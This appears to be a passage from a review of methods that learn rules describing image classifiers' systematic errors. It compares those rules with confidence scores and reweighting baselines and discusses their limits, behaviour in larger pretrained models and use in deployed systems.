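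Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 small and medium-sized data sets. They measured average precision, the share of flagged cases that are errors, averaged over different thresholds. RED was significantly better than the confidence score on 87 data sets and significantly worse on none. The gains were modest on image networks. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, average precision rose from 47.1% to 49.9% and from 48.8% to 52.5%. For a third network, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it rose from 71.8% to 73.4%.

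The plain confidence score had an average rank of 2.9 among eight methods, behind RED at 1.4 but ahead of two methods that train another neural network to detect errors, which averaged 5.3 and 6.1. Kricheli and colleagues compared their rules with a neural network trained to predict errors, and the rules scored 2 to 9 points higher on F1. That comparison was sensible, but the plain confidence score may have been harder to beat.

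The GPS study reports accuracy gains over the same network without rules. RED would be an interesting comparison, because the rules were meant to warn of unfamiliar kinds of transport. In Qiu and Miikkulainen's tests, RED's variance was better than the confidence score at detecting artificial inputs unlike the training data on 101 of 125 data sets, and worse on 9. Those inputs were random noise, though, and a scooter's track is much more like a bicycle's than noise is.

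A fair comparison would let each method flag the same number of images. In the worked example, the rule "predicted motorcycle and facing north" flags 50 images and catches 30 errors. An engineer could instead flag the 50 images with the lowest confidence scores. If 35 of them were errors, the score would be the better detector, but the rule might still catch errors that the score misses, especially those the classifier made with high confidence. The engineer can also use the rule to decide which photographs to collect, which is harder with a low score because it gives no reason for the error.

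Like error rules, RED has to learn from the classifier's errors, so neither method has anything to learn from if the classifier gets every available labelled case right.

### Repairing without rules

A repair guided by rules should do better than one that ignores them. Four of the methods covered so far were tested against a simpler alternative that took the same effort. For each method, the table shows what share of the total improvement the alternative also achieved.

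| Method | Simpler alternative | Share of the gain it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| SEDE | Random simulated images | 25% on one network; accuracy fell on the other two |
| Premise | Random sentences | About 17% |
| *HiBug2* | Random photographs | 13% to 63%, depending on the task |
| LADDER | Best of five reweighting or rebalancing methods | 38% to 97%, depending on the data set |

Random data produced less than half of the gain in most of these tests, so selecting the data helped. Reweighting was a much stronger alternative, and on the celebrity photographs GroupDRO achieved 97% of LADDER's gain.

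GroupDRO needs to know which group each training case belongs to, but some reweighting methods do not. JTT, for example, trains a classifier, gives extra weight to the cases it got wrong, and trains again. On Waterbirds, JTT achieved about 70% of LADDER's gain, but it does not describe the errors. GEORGE, the clustering method mentioned above, is another repair of this kind. It splits each class into clusters and retrains the classifier to do as well as possible on the cluster where it performs worst.

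SEDE, Premise and HiBug2 all beat random data, but it is unclear whether they would beat simpler alternatives such as reweighting. An engineer with access to the training code should probably try reweighting first, because it takes little effort and needs no vocabulary. But a rule that guides data collection could do more when the training set lacks certain kinds of images, since reweighting cannot supply them.

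The studies of vehicles, GPS tracks, label constraints and biased filters ran no control of this kind.

### Errors that have no short rule

Even a perfect search can fail if no short rule describes the errors. This can happen because the vocabulary lacks the right predicate, as in the example of the backlit bicycles, but it can also happen when the vocabulary is complete.

Suppose six conditions each make an image slightly harder to classify: blur, dusk, rain, distance, tilt and partial cover. Each affects a random 20% of images, independently of the others, and the classifier fails on any image with at least three of them. It then misclassifies about 99 of every 1,000 images. The table shows what rules of different lengths would find.

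| Rule | Images that fit | Errors among them | Confidence | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 200 | 53 | 26% | 53% |
| Blur and dusk | 40 | 24 | 59% | 24% |
| Blur, dusk and rain | 8 | 8 | 100% | 8% |

No single rule is both accurate and broad. A complete description takes 20 rules with three conditions each, and SliceLine's default settings would exclude all of them because each matches only about 8 images. SliceLine would return pairs such as "blur and dusk" and "rain and tilt", which look like separate weaknesses. An engineer who collected more blurred dusk photographs might fix part of the problem without noticing the general cause.

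The older rules of Towell and Shavlik could express this case in one line, because they allow conditions such as "at least three of these six". So whether a set of errors has a short description depends on the form of the rules as well as the predicates. A classifier's errors could also depend on small differences in many features, which rules of this form would not describe briefly either.

Reporting the share of errors that the rules cover would reveal the problem. If ten rules together cover 15% of the errors, the engineer knows that most errors remain unexplained, however convincing the rules look. This share should be measured on cases that the learner did not use. The report should also give the share of all cases that the rules match, because rules that match 30% of all cases would cover about 30% of the errors by chance.

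Unlike SpotCheck's discovery rate, this figure requires no knowledge of the true weaknesses, so anyone with labelled data can calculate it.

Few of the studies make this figure easy to find. The GPS study reports it, though probably not for new tracks. Readers have to work out an upper limit for the driving scenes from the size of each slice. Collevati and colleagues give only the number of learned rules that agree with each candidate.

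### Larger pretrained models

Most of the evidence comes from small classifiers. Collevati and colleagues used the second-smallest version of YOLOv5, while SpotCheck, dcbench and the user study used ResNet-18, a small network by current standards. The results may not carry over to models trained on far more data.

Some findings suggest that systematic errors remain after pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general collection of data. In the user study, people found groups where a pretrained network's accuracy was at least 20 points lower, even though nobody had planted failures in it. BLIP, a larger pretrained model, confused black bears with sloth bears when a man-made object was in view. Newer vision-language models still make systematic mistakes about materials.

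Specific failures do disappear in newer models, though. Premise found colour and position patterns in the errors of a 2016 question-answering model but not in those of a 2019 one. A rule describes one classifier at one time, so engineers have to learn the rules again when the classifier changes.

Weak slices may also be harder to notice in larger models. In Collevati and colleagues' generated scenes, all the vehicle detectors scored close to 1 on mAP, a standard overall measure of detection, even though one of them missed a fifth of the urban bicycles. In a stronger model, a serious weakness could lower the overall score even less, and the learner would have fewer errors from which to find it.

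A direct test would run models of increasing size on the same labelled images and compare the error rate on each slice with the overall error rate. Suppose a small model misclassifies 75% of north-facing bicycles and 10% of all images, while a large model misclassifies 15% and 2%. North-facing bicycles are still 7.5 times as likely as the average image to be misclassified. If the large model's error rate on them were 2%, it would no longer be especially weak on them. Stan and colleagues list formal reasoning at the scale of foundation models (large models trained on broad data for many uses) among the field's open problems.

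### Use in deployed systems

All the experiments in the opening table used stored data sets or simulators. IARPA funded the GPS work, and the Bosch Center for AI supported that of Collevati and colleagues. Both backers have practical interests, but their funding doesn't show that anyone relies on the rules in deployed systems.

Finding a weak group can matter in practice. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2018 audit in which Buolamwini and Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis systems were much less accurate for women with darker skin. The finding led researchers to change how they put together face data sets and contributed to the public debate about regulation. However, the auditors chose skin type and gender themselves and needed no rule learner to combine them.

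Using learned rules in a deployed system would add work that the experiments leave out. Operators would have to record which version of the classifier each rule describes, recheck the rules after every retraining, and monitor whether the rules' confidence holds on new data. Stan and colleagues recommend logging these version links, together with the rules applied and the constraints violated, so that auditors can trace a decision. They found explicit links to policy or risk controls in only a minority of the studies they reviewed.
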